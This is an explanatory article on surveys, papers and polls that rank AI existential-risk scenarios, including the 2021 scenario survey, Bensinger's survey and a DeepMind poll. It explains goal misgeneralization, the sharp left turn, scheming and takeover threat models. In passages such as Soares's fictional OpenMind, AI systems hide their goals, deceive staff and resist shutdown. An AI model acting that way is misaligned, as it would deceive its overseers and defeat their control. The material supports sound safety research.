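# How AI safety researchers rank existential-risk scenarios in surveys, papers and funding

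## What exactly is being ranked?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many people who work in AI safety, which aims to prevent large-scale harm from advanced AI systems, think such systems could cause one, but they disagree about how. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky described the original scenarios. In the best-known scenario from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Other writers later criticized these scenarios and proposed alternatives, including a war between humans that AI makes worse and the deliberate misuse of AI. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett wrote in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) that it was no longer clear which scenarios experts found most plausible, so they polled researchers. Others have since run more surveys, and some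 have counted papers and grants instead.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares wrote that almost nobody was working on what he considers a central technical difficulty, the possibility that an AI system's abilities leap ahead while its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the goals its designers intended, fails. Whether he is right depends partly on what one counts, because a researcher can think this scenario likely, want the next grant to go to a different problem, and spend the working week on something unrelated to either.

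### Scenarios and agendas

A risk scenario, which researchers also call a threat model, is a description of how AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. Rohin Shah divides a threat model into two parts in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a talk he gave while at the AI company DeepMind. The development model describes how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, which in his talk means any powerful AI system). The risk model describes how that system then causes the catastrophe.

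In *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), DeepMind's AGI safety team reviewed published threat models and divided them differently, by technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. The cause may be specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong behavior during training, or goal misgeneralization, in which the system learns a wrong goal that becomes apparent only in new situations. The path may involve a system that seeks power, or the interaction of many systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop.

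Scenarios also differ in breadth. Misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals take control from humans, covers both sudden and gradual versions, so a researcher who names it as the greatest danger could expect either. AI-enabled human takeover is a separate scenario, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting, illegitimate power. Scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from its overseers to pursue them later, is often a step toward misaligned takeover. If a survey lists the two as separate scenarios, respondents may count the same future twice.

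A research agenda is a line of work with shared methods or aims, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. Interpretability may help overseers catch a scheming system or see, before deployment, what goal a system has learned. In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat interpretability as an aid to several other defenses. They also expect much of their technical work on misuse and misalignment to help with structural risks, which arise from the interplay of many people, organizations and AI systems. A count of interpretability papers therefore does not show which catastrophe, if any, the researchers had in mind.

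### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. The usual example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin yields a reward of 10, and everything else yields 0. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

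The reward was correct throughout. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score in every training level, so the training didn't distinguish between them, and going right appears to have been easier to learn. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent learned the intended goal far more reliably. Even without that change, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a player who couldn't see it would have, so "ignores the coin" is a fair but slightly exaggerated summary of its behavior.

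An agent that died at the first obstacle would have shown a different fault, a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues draw this line formally. Let *R* be the intended reward and *τ* the agent's trajectory, its sequence of states and actions in the new environment. They compare two probabilities: *p*<sub>agt</sub>(*τ*), the probability of that trajectory under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward function, and *p*<sub>dev</sub>(*τ*), its probability under a mixture of "devices", which are policies that optimize nothing. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little of *R* in the new environment while, on average,

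*p*<sub>agt</sub>(*τ*) > *p*<sub>dev</sub>(*τ*).

The behavior looks purposeful but is aimed at the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, the paper would call it a capability failure.

Both teams consider competent failures more dangerous because a system that skillfully pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that breaks down. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells the coin case to show that even a perfectly specified goal does not prevent this kind of failure.

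In CoinRun, though, moving the coin changed the agent's surroundings but not its skill. In the sharp left turn, the system itself also changes.

### The sharp left turn

Abrupt misgeneralization is goal misgeneralization that comes with a sudden, broad jump in capability, so that alignment that held before the jump fails after it. The best-known version is a scenario that Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects to happen and calls the sharp left turn. He guesses that some team will eventually build a system that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that this system will threaten the world more or less on its own. It would need little explicit training for its most impressive feats, much as humans reached the moon without evolving for rocketry. Its alignment would turn out to be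 shallow at the same time as its capabilities jumped.

His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that passed on their genes. Those apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and both drives served reproduction well. Their descendants could reason about reproduction directly, but they did not make it their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

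Soares also describes a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives that the staff describe in plain English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as accurately as other questions. The staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. Its habits of accurate thinking carry over to new domains, but its willingness to accept shutdown does not, and the system begins to resist shutdown and to deceive the staff when that is useful.

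Soares argues that competence would carry over where alignment fails. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so they all make a system more generally competent. Nothing pushes its goals toward the designers' goals as strongly. A competent system could have many different goals, and survival is useful for most of them, so a more competent system has more reason to override whatever training made it accept being switched off. None of this requires recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system redesigns itself to become more capable. Soares says the turn could happen that way, but points out that humans outstripped other animals without it.

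Soares admits that he states this position more than he argues for it. He reports the objection that some larger organization would already have a slightly weaker system and would use it to stop any newcomer from taking control of the future. He replies that humans did break sharply from earlier trends when they used machines to outdo other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Critics answer that natural selection was not an intelligent designer, or that culture made the difference and AI systems will enter a world that already has it. Soares's reply rests on one case. He also thinks most of the evidence that could have given advance warning has already come in, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late, which he concedes is an awkward feature of his model. He writes that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind,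 and so might AI systems passing certain capability thresholds without the turn he predicts.

An argument of this kind is hard to put to a vote as a whole. In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, who posts as Vika, and three colleagues split it into claims that people can accept or reject separately. Their post belongs to the collection *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022). The claims are these:

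1. Capabilities generalize far. Some AI system performs well in many domains that its training did not target. In a stronger version of the claim, its abilities in all these domains arrive at the same time, and in a discrete jump.
2. Alignment techniques that worked earlier fail during the transition, because the new system gets its abilities in a new way or reaches a qualitatively higher level.
3. Humans cannot step in. Either they do not notice, because events move too fast or because they are not paying attention, or they notice and cannot solve the problem in time.

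Krakovna and colleagues treat simultaneity and suddenness as optional parts of the first claim that raise the risk. Abrupt misgeneralization includes both. The researchers also suggest how steady progress could end in a jump. A system may improve at many skills while one missing skill holds the others back. If that skill is situational awareness, an understanding of what the system is and how people train and deploy it, then once the system gains it, it can plan with abilities it already had.

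In a follow-up post, Soares reviewed a range of current research proposals to explain why he thought the field neglected the problem. He compared agendas with a scenario, and relied on his own judgment alone to decide which agendas would still work after the turn.

### Misgeneralization without the jump

The Google DeepMind safety plan accepts goal misgeneralization but rejects abruptness. Shah, Irpan and colleagues name goal misgeneralization and specification gaming as the two possible sources of misalignment. Goal misgeneralization also plays a part in the risk that concerns them most, deceptive alignment. In this severe form of scheming, an AI system deliberately disempowers humans to achieve a long-term goal that it knows its designers do not want. The researchers put the chance that misgeneralization produces such goals anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

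Yet the plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps. It can tolerate sudden improvements only if they are not too large or frequent and are confined to narrow skills. It cites evidence that large discontinuities have been rare in technologies people were working hard to improve, and that scores on broad benchmarks have been fairly predictable from the amount of computation. Scores on single tasks do sometimes leap, but seldom from chance level to above 90% in one step of scaling. The plan calls this evidence "relatively robust" but does not rule out exceptions. The historical record concerns other technologies, and the benchmark scores came from AI systems of early 2025 and before, which had not reached the level at which Soares expects the turn. Using either as evidence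 against him therefore requires extrapolation.

"Smoothly" here means relative to the inputs, not over calendar time. Shah, Irpan and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research and set off a runaway acceleration that leaves people very little time to react. A researcher can therefore deny a discontinuity and still expect a change that feels sudden to anyone living through it. Likewise, a survey respondent who predicts very rapid progress has not thereby endorsed the sharp left turn.

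Shah, Irpan and colleagues conclude that if capabilities grow continuously, developers can test their methods on each generation of systems, find the flaws in time, and need not yet prepare for arbitrarily capable systems. If Soares is right, success on earlier systems would give developers false comfort, as it did the OpenMind staff.

### Four things a study can measure

A study that claims to rank risks may be measuring any of four quantities. One is the total probability of catastrophe: a person's credence, meaning the probability they assign to a claim, that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at all. Another is the conditional probability of each scenario, given that an AI-caused existential catastrophe has happened. Multiplying the two gives the probability that the scenario comes true:

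P(scenario) = P(catastrophe) × P(scenario | catastrophe).

Suppose a researcher puts the total risk at 20% and attributes a tenth of it to one scenario, which gives that scenario a 2% chance of happening. A colleague puts the total at 2% and attributes half of it to the same scenario, which gives it a 1% chance. The colleague ranks the scenario far higher among the possible causes, but thinks it is half as likely to happen as the first researcher does.

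Conditional questions let researchers who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe compare their views on its likely cause. DeepMind's safety team considered which threat model would most likely be to blame if a misaligned AI system caused an existential catastrophe, and stressed that the answer was independent of how probable such a catastrophe was. In their 2021 survey, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked a wider group a conditional question about five named scenarios. When a commenter objected that the answers gave no guidance on what to do, one of the three agreed, explaining that they had asked what respondents thought would have gone wrong and had left interventions to other surveys.

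Marginal priority is where a person thinks the next unit of money or effort should go, given current spending. Someone may consider a scenario likely and still prefer to fund another, because the likely one already has plenty of people working on it or nobody knows how to make progress on it. Respondents can also read questions about marginal priority differently. If they assume a fixed budget, more for one risk means less for another, but if they assume a growing budget, they can ask for more for every risk. A commenter on a 2026 poll, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, suspected that different participants had read its question in these two ways.

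The last kind of evidence is observed work, meaning the papers researchers write and the projects funders pay for. It shows how people behave without relying on their answers to a questionnaire. But people choose projects for many reasons besides the danger they fear most, including their training, their employer and the experiments that today's models allow. Papers and grants are also easier to sort by research agenda than by risk scenario.

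Surveys usually summarize their answers as a median (the middle answer) or a mean (the average). If five researchers give a scenario 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 70%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 18%. A selection effect can skew either figure if the people who answer differ systematically from the group being studied. Earlier polls of AI experts were open to this problem, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, because the least speculative-minded experts might have thought the whole issue stupid and not returned the survey.

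## What did the 2021 survey ask, and what did it find?

Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett ran their survey online in August 2020 and published the results in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They invited 135 researchers in AI safety and AI governance, and 75 (56%) replied.

The invitations went to some independent researchers and to staff at leading organizations in the two fields. Some of these organizations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, do mainly technical research. Others, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, study policy. The list also included AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Montreal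 institute Mila, the Partnership on AI, and the funder Open Philanthropy. It did not include the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind.

Earlier polls had asked AI experts in general. The 2021 survey covered people who already thought AI might be dangerous and had made the problem their career, as Scott Alexander, a blogger who had seen the full, unpublished paper, points out in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. This makes it a poor guide to whether AI is dangerous, since anyone who thought AI harmless would probably have chosen other work. It is more useful for learning how AI might be dangerous, because the respondents have spent time on the scenarios.

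### The five scenarios

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked each respondent for the conditional probability of five scenarios and of a catch-all option, "other scenarios". They chose the five that had been most prominent in earlier discussions:

- **"Superintelligence".** A single AI system with "goals that are hostile to humanity" quickly becomes capable of "complete world domination". The future then contains very little of what people value.
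- **Part 2 of "What failure looks like"**, an essay by Paul Christiano. Developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence. Once the systems are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- **Part 1 of "What failure looks like".** AI systems pursue "easy-to-measure goals" in place of the goals people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. This excludes any future that fits one of the two scenarios above.
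- **War.** Developments in AI worsen "some kind of war between humans", which causes the catastrophe. The immediate cause is deliberate human action, with AI-enabled, nuclear or other weapons, but there would have been no catastrophe without the developments in AI.
- **Misuse.** One or more actors intentionally misuse AI and cause the catastrophe. This excludes misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI.

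The two scenarios from Christiano's essay are less familiar than the others. Alexander illustrates Part 1 with a robot police officer built to reduce the crime rate. It lowers the measured rate by making it as hard as possible for people to report crimes, which leaves them no safer. In Part 2, AI systems behave well because good behavior keeps them running and in charge of important resources. Then something unusual weakens human control, and many of them switch to their real goals at once.

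The researchers asked respondents not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This kept out some guesswork, but it may also have raised the estimates for scenarios that few people had studied, since those who had studied them may have done so because they found them plausible.

### The answers

Respondents gave the five named scenarios similar probabilities. The median conditional probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were between 15% and 18% for the five and 25% for "other scenarios".

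The catch-all option ranked highest, with a median of 20%, but it combines different scenarios, so this figure does not mean that any one of them is more likely than war or misuse. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind. Most of these had no published account, and the rest had been studied less than the five on the list.

Behind the similar medians, individual answers varied a great deal. One measure of this is the interquartile range, the distance between the answer a quarter of the way up the sorted list and the answer three quarters of the way up. It was between 15 and 31 percentage points for every option. For "Superintelligence" the two quartiles were 5% and 20%, so about a quarter of respondents gave it 5% or less and about a quarter gave it 20% or more. (Separately, 69% said they had lowered their estimate of this scenario since entering the field.)

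The mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between a respondent's answer and the mean answer, was between 9 and 18 points depending on the scenario, and 13 for "Superintelligence". Each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. At the low end, 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario, and 51% gave 5% or less to at least two.

Respondents were not very confident in their probability estimates. Their median certainty was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant that they had picked their answers at random and 6 meant that they were as sure as they would be of the odds for a fair die. This scale does not measure how strongly someone favors a scenario. For example, a researcher could be certain that all six options were equally likely, or give one of them 70% and be very unsure of that estimate.

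Alexander was surprised that war and misuse did not rank above "Superintelligence". He wrote that even if the more speculative story is correct, people could do terrible things with AI before it happens. He also noticed a slight tendency for respondents to worry about their own field. People in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse, while people in technical work gave more to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. From the graphs, he estimated the difference at roughly 10% versus 15%, which is small compared with the differences between individuals.

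### How similar medians hide strong opinions

The six medians, five of 10% to 12.5% and one of 20%, add up to between 70% and 82.5%. Medians need not add up to 100%, even if every respondent's answers do.

Suppose six researchers each think a different one of the six options is most likely, and each gives that option 75% and the other five 5% apiece. Every option then receives one answer of 75% and five of 5%, so its median is 5% and its mean is 16.7%. The six medians add up to only 30%, while the six means add up to 100%. Someone who saw only these averages might conclude that the researchers had no idea which option was most likely, although all six had a firm opinion.

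If everyone had instead divided the probability evenly, the median and mean would both have been 16.7% for every option. The survey's results lie between these two cases. A minority of high answers pulls the means for the named scenarios above the medians.

The six means, five between 15% and 18% and one of 25%, add up to between 100% and 115%. They would have added up to 100% if every respondent had answered for every option and made the answers total 100%. A small excess could come from rounding, from overlap between the scenarios, or from the one-hour rule, which meant that different groups of people answered for different scenarios.

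To show how large the disagreement was, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett compared it with an extreme case. Imagine that the respondents form six equal camps, and each camp puts 100% on its own option and 0% on the rest. The mean for each option is 16.7%. One sixth of the respondents are 83.3 points away from that mean, and the other five sixths are 16.7 points away, so the mean absolute deviation is

(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) ≈ 27.8 points,

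or about 28. If everyone agreed, it would be 0. The observed deviations of 9 to 18 points are about one third to two thirds of the extreme value, and the figure for "Superintelligence" is a little under half of it. The benchmark is slightly too low for "other scenarios". With a mean of 25%, complete polarization would produce a deviation of 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5 points.

These figures support the claim of considerable disagreement. The published summary also reports less convincing figures, that 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% to at least two and 64% to at least three, as a sign that most people thought some scenarios quite unlikely. But an even split across the six options would give each only 16.7%. A respondent with no strong preference could give three options 10% each and the other three 23.3% each, and would count toward all three percentages. The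 answers of 5% or less and of 70% or more are better evidence.

The respondents also did not divide into two or three schools. When a reader asked whether people who favored one scenario tended to favor another, Clarke posted the correlations in the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* and described them as weak. If one group had worried about hostile machines and another about hostile people, estimates for war and misuse should have risen and fallen together. Clarke added that the correlations might have been stronger without the one-hour rule.

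Some of the spread may reflect unstable answers rather than disagreement. People who rate their own certainty at 2 out of 6 might well give different numbers a month later, and a survey that asks each person once cannot separate that instability from considered differences of opinion.

### Half the probability on misaligned AI

"Superintelligence" and the two parts of "What failure looks like" all describe complete or partial takeover by misaligned AI. When the researchers added up each person's estimates for these three scenarios, the median total was 50%. They concluded that concern about this kind of takeover was still prevalent but far from the only concern.

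The median of 50% is hard to interpret because three of the six options involved misaligned AI. A respondent who had no opinion and gave every option the same probability would also have put 50% on misaligned AI. If the questionnaire had divided war into nuclear war and other war, the same respondent would have put three sevenths, or 43%, on it. The median therefore can't show that researchers saw misalignment as the main danger. It does rule out the possibility that most of them had stopped taking misalignment seriously and now worried mainly about what people would do with AI.

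The three separate medians, each 10% to 12.5%, add up to between 30% and 37.5%, but the median total is higher. This can happen because a researcher who gives "Superintelligence" a very low probability may give Part 2 a high one, and another may do the reverse. Both expect misaligned AI to be responsible but disagree about how. A survey that offered "misaligned AI" as a single option would have missed this disagreement and would probably have ranked that option clearly first.

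### Weaknesses in the design

The survey's definition of a catastrophe due to AI was very broad. An existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) counted as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes disasters that AI causes directly, disasters that would not have occurred without AI, and futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it permanently falls far short of what it could have achieved.

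*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* counted a catastrophe as due to AI if different decisions about AI would have avoided it. One reader pointed out that this would include a nuclear war that destroyed civilization in 2050, even if nobody had built AGI by then, as long as an aligned AGI would have prevented the war. One of the survey's authors replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. Daniel Filan, who had taken the survey, remembered being unsure whether to count them. Another reader objected that the definition lumped together the dangers of too much AI and too little.

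The author guessed that few respondents had thought of this and that it probably had not distorted the results much, but admitted it was hard to tell. Any effect would appear in the catch-all "other scenarios", which had the highest median. The 2050 war does not fit the "War" scenario, in which AI developments make the catastrophe possible, or any of the other four, so a respondent who took the definition literally would have had to put it under the catch-all.

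The scenarios also overlap, as several respondents pointed out, although the descriptions remove some double counting, for example by excluding AI-driven war from misuse. If terrorists deliberately released a hostile AI system that soon ruled the world, the catastrophe would fit both "Misuse" and "Superintelligence". The team had struggled with this before the launch, when about ten people tested the questionnaire while thinking aloud. One tester would ask for a change that the next would ask to undo. Some of the apparent disagreement may come from respondents resolving the overlap in different ways and so answering slightly different questions.

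Outsiders can't check how much, because the published account is abbreviated. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered the full results on request and said they might publish them later, but they had promised participants that nobody else would see the raw answers. The abbreviated version gives a range for the five medians but not the median for each scenario, so readers can't tell which came first. With 75 respondents and a gap of at most 2.5 points, the order would not mean much anyway.

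The team did not register its hypotheses or methods of analysis in advance. This does not affect a median, but it matters for the conclusion that disagreement was "considerable", because the researchers chose the statistics supporting that conclusion after seeing the data. They advised readers to treat the findings cautiously, as one piece of evidence among many.

In 2023 a commenter, Maxime Riché, tried to derive priorities from the scenario probabilities by matching each scenario with a field that could make it less likely. He calculated that work on cooperation was half as important as work on the hard version of the alignment problem. Clarke replied on the survey's discussion page that he doubted the data could support this, because respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and no field corresponds to exactly one scenario. For instance, some improvements in cooperation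 would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. He thought it would be more useful to compare specific plans.

Riché answered that uncertainty might be a reason to spread effort over more kinds of risk, and that the three misalignment scenarios did not overlap much with war and misuse. He has a point about diversification, since preparing for only one scenario is risky when nobody knows which is most likely. But the survey is not precise enough to support his ratio of two to one, which also leaves out how much people already spend on each field and how much more they could achieve.

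### Bensinger's survey of total risk

*"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a shorter survey that Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran from 3 to 26 May 2021, just before the other team published its results. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 (about 38%) replied. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, FHI, CHAI, Open Philanthropy and elsewhere. He also invited people at DeepMind, but no respondent named it as an affiliation.

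The survey asked respondents how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons. The median answer was 20% (mean about 30%) for humanity not having done enough technical AI safety research, and 30% (mean about 40%) for AI systems not having done what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

Bensinger explained that "enough" research meant a huge effort by a whole civilization. His example was ten thousand top researchers, running as computer emulations of human brains, who work together on safety for what feels to them like 200 years, well before anyone builds AGI. Respondents still interpreted the questions differently. One gave 15% for insufficient research, assuming that the ten thousand would hand a blueprint to whoever was building the AI system, who might not follow it. That respondent would have answered about 30%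 if the researchers built the system themselves. Another gave 50% for unintended behavior but thought that "maybe" 15% was right on the narrowest plausible reading, which excluded futures where AI systems fall short merely because they are not advanced enough.

The survey also tested a prediction Bensinger had made in 2017, that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organizations would assign a probability of more than 10% to a statement close to his question about insufficient research. Of the 19 technical or strategy researchers who named one of those organizations in 2021, 11 (58%) gave an answer above 10%. Bensinger thought this result partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but also cast some doubt on his original prediction.

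Shah (2021) discussed both surveys in *How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, an issue of his AI alignment newsletter. He called Bensinger's numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and warned readers not to cite them as an expert forecast of doom. Answers ranged from about 1% to about 99%, and many selection effects could have influenced who replied. He saw the disagreement over scenarios in the other survey as another reason not to take the totals too seriously.

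### Why the two results can't be multiplied

Multiplying the total risk from Bensinger by a scenario's share of it from Carlier, Clarke and Schuett may not give a reliable estimate of that scenario's risk. For example, 30% for the total and 10% for "Superintelligence" would give 3%.

But the two percentages refer to different sets of catastrophes. Bensinger's 30% covers only futures that go wrong because AI systems do something their deployers did not intend. The 10% is a share of all AI catastrophes, including wars and deliberate misuse. If a researcher attributes half of all AI catastrophes to misalignment and a tenth to "Superintelligence", then "Superintelligence" accounts for a fifth of the misalignment catastrophes. The right multiplier for that researcher would be 20%, and the result would be 6%.

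The respondents differed as well. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also asked about total risk, and Alexander reports a median of about 10%, with answers from 0.1% to 100%. (The median was about 5% for the next 50 years, and about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent a catastrophe.) Their definition included war and misuse, so their 10% median should have been higher than Bensinger's figure for unintended behavior alone, but it was a third as high.

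The difference may be partly due to who replied. Among respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the other, and MIRI staff gave much higher estimates than anyone else. But after removing MIRI staff and everyone who named no employer, the median for unintended behavior was still 26%. The format may also have contributed, because Bensinger let people enter any probability, while the other survey listed fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger also suspected that an online discussion before his survey, or knowing that he considered the risk high, had influenced some respondents.

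Even if a single group had answered both questions, multiplying the medians could give the wrong result. Here are three imaginary researchers:

| Researcher | Total risk | Share due to the scenario | Probability of the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| C | 50% | 8% | 4% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 3% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 1%, but the median researcher gives the scenario a 3% probability. The correct method is to multiply each person's two answers and then take the median. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett could do this with the raw data because they collected both answers from the same people, but readers cannot do it from the published summary.

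## What do researchers say about abrupt misgeneralization when asked?

No broad survey of AI safety researchers appears to have asked how likely abrupt misgeneralization is. The closest scenario in the 2021 survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett is "Superintelligence", in which one hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate of this scenario since their first year in the field.

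That may mean researchers had come to find sudden jumps less plausible or, as Carlier, Clarke and Schuett pointed out, that they had come to think other scenarios would happen first. In the second case, they could still find a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to something far more powerful, as plausible as before.

Suppose a researcher once gave the scenario a 20% chance. She later decides there is a 30% chance that a war or a slower AI takeover will ruin civilization before anyone can build such a system. If she hasn't changed her mind about the other 70% of futures, her estimate falls to 0.7 × 20%, or 14%. She now counts among the 69%, although her view of fast takeoff is the same.

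A drop could also result from how people enter the field, since someone who joins because one scenario alarmed them starts with a high estimate for it, which has more room to fall. Respondents also had to remember what they believed years earlier. The published figure does not show how far their estimates fell, so a researcher who went from 60% to 55% counts the same as one who went from 60% to 5%.

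The scenario's name may have added to the confusion. The survey team gave it the title of Bostrom's book, which describes many scenarios, and later thought this was probably a mistake. Some respondents may have been reporting how their opinion of the book had changed.

The 69% shows that the best-known story of a sudden takeover had lost support among people who stayed in the field, but not whether they had come to doubt the jump itself.

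### How a believer could have answered

Even the current estimates for "Superintelligence" do not measure belief in abrupt misgeneralization, because the survey's description leaves out much of what defines that scenario. The table compares the three options that someone who believes in abrupt misgeneralization might have chosen.

| | Sudden jump in capability | Alignment that held before the jump | Wrong goal due to misgeneralization |
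|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt misgeneralization | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Superintelligence" | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Part 2 of "What failure looks like" | Not specified | Not specified | Possible |
| "Other scenarios" | Up to the respondent | Up to the respondent | Up to the respondent |

Someone who shares Soares's guess that a single system will threaten the world more or less on its own would probably have chosen "Superintelligence". Part 2 of "What failure looks like", in which developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence, better describes the future expected by a researcher who thinks several companies will reach the critical level at about the same time, each with a system that had seemed safe until then. Someone else who expects abrupt misgeneralization might have thought that neither description mentioned the important part, that alignment worked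 and then stopped working, and put the probability under "other scenarios".

Conversely, a researcher could give "Superintelligence" a high probability without having misgeneralization in mind. They might expect the hostile goals to come from a badly specified reward, or expect that the developers will never have had any success at alignment.

The survey's means leave a wide range for the probability that respondents gave to abrupt misgeneralization. "Superintelligence" and Part 2 each had a mean between 15% and 18%, and "other scenarios" had a mean of 25%, so the three add up to between 55% and 61%. The average conditional probability of abrupt misgeneralization could therefore be anywhere from zero, if no respondent meant it by any of the three, to about 60%, if every respondent meant it by all three.

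### The DeepMind team's poll

A small poll at DeepMind came much closer to the question. Eight members of its alignment team rated Yudkowsky's 43 published arguments that AGI would probably end in disaster. Krakovna, who ran the poll, published the results on 12 August 2022 as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. On the same day, she and three colleagues published their post dividing the sharp left turn into separate claims.

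The anonymous respondents rated each argument on a scale from "agree" to "disagree", with "unclear" in the middle, and could add written reasons. Some worked from Yudkowsky's original text and others from one- or two-sentence summaries, though all had read the original at some point.

The team then picked out the arguments that had drawn the most agreement, the most disagreement and the most controversy. Seven of the arguments bear directly on abrupt misgeneralization:

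| Argument, with its number in Yudkowsky's list | Response |
|---|---|
| 8. The easiest ways for an AI system to solve the problems people want solved also work on problems they don't want it to solve. | Most agreement |
| 14. Some problems may first appear only in fully dangerous settings. | Most agreement |
| 16. Training a system on an exact, simple objective doesn't make the system itself pursue that objective. | Most agreement |
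| 13. Many alignment problems of superintelligence won't appear naturally at lower, safe levels of capability. | Most controversial |
| 15. Fast capability gains seem likely, and may break many of the conditions that alignment depends on at the same time. | Most controversial |
| 21. Once capabilities start to generalize far, they generalize further than alignment. | Most controversial |
| 22. General intelligence has a simple core, but alignment does not. | Most controversial |

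The team mostly accepted the arguments for ordinary goal misgeneralization. Argument 16 is similar to the lesson of the CoinRun experiment, in which the agent learned to run to the right even though the reward was correct. One respondent thought the argument was overstated, because training on most objectives makes a system pursue them more than it otherwise would, but strongly agreed with a weaker version, that developers don't get an aligned system automatically.

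The disagreement was about the parts that would make misgeneralization abrupt. Four people gave reasons for their ratings of argument 15, which is the closest of the seven to a sudden jump:

- One agreed, and expected both AI development and the wider world to "get very crazy very fast" after roughly human-level AI.
- One mostly agreed, as a guess about the nature of intelligence.
- One mostly agreed but added that "fast need not imply discontinuous".
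- One chose "unclear", doubting that fast gains were likely but accepting that they would break the conditions for alignment if they happened.

Three of the four therefore leaned toward expecting fast gains. But the third of these comments shows that someone can agree with argument 15 without expecting the sharp left turn. A system could improve very quickly through a long series of small steps, and its developers might have time to check some of them. Another respondent had the same reservation about Yudkowsky's opening argument, that human ability is not an upper limit for AI. They agreed with the argument but not with the implication that AI would pass the human level in a discontinuous jump.

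Only two people explained their ratings of argument 21. One agreed with it. The other mostly agreed that capabilities would outrun alignment by default, but was hopeful that an AI system might carry its values into new situations, as humans do. Since the team listed this argument among the most controversial, other respondents presumably rated it lower, but none of them explained why. The written comments therefore probably make the team look more sympathetic to the argument than it was.

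Argument 22 supports argument 21, for the reason Soares gives. One respondent replied that "help this agent" seems like a fairly simple core for alignment. Another thought there might be a system that, once close enough to alignment, would tend to become more aligned over time.

Only one respondent, who was anonymous, mentioned the sharp left turn in a written comment. They mostly disagreed with argument 12, that operating at a highly intelligent level is drastically different from operating at a less intelligent one, because it "relies on the sharp left turn, which doesn't seem that likely to me".

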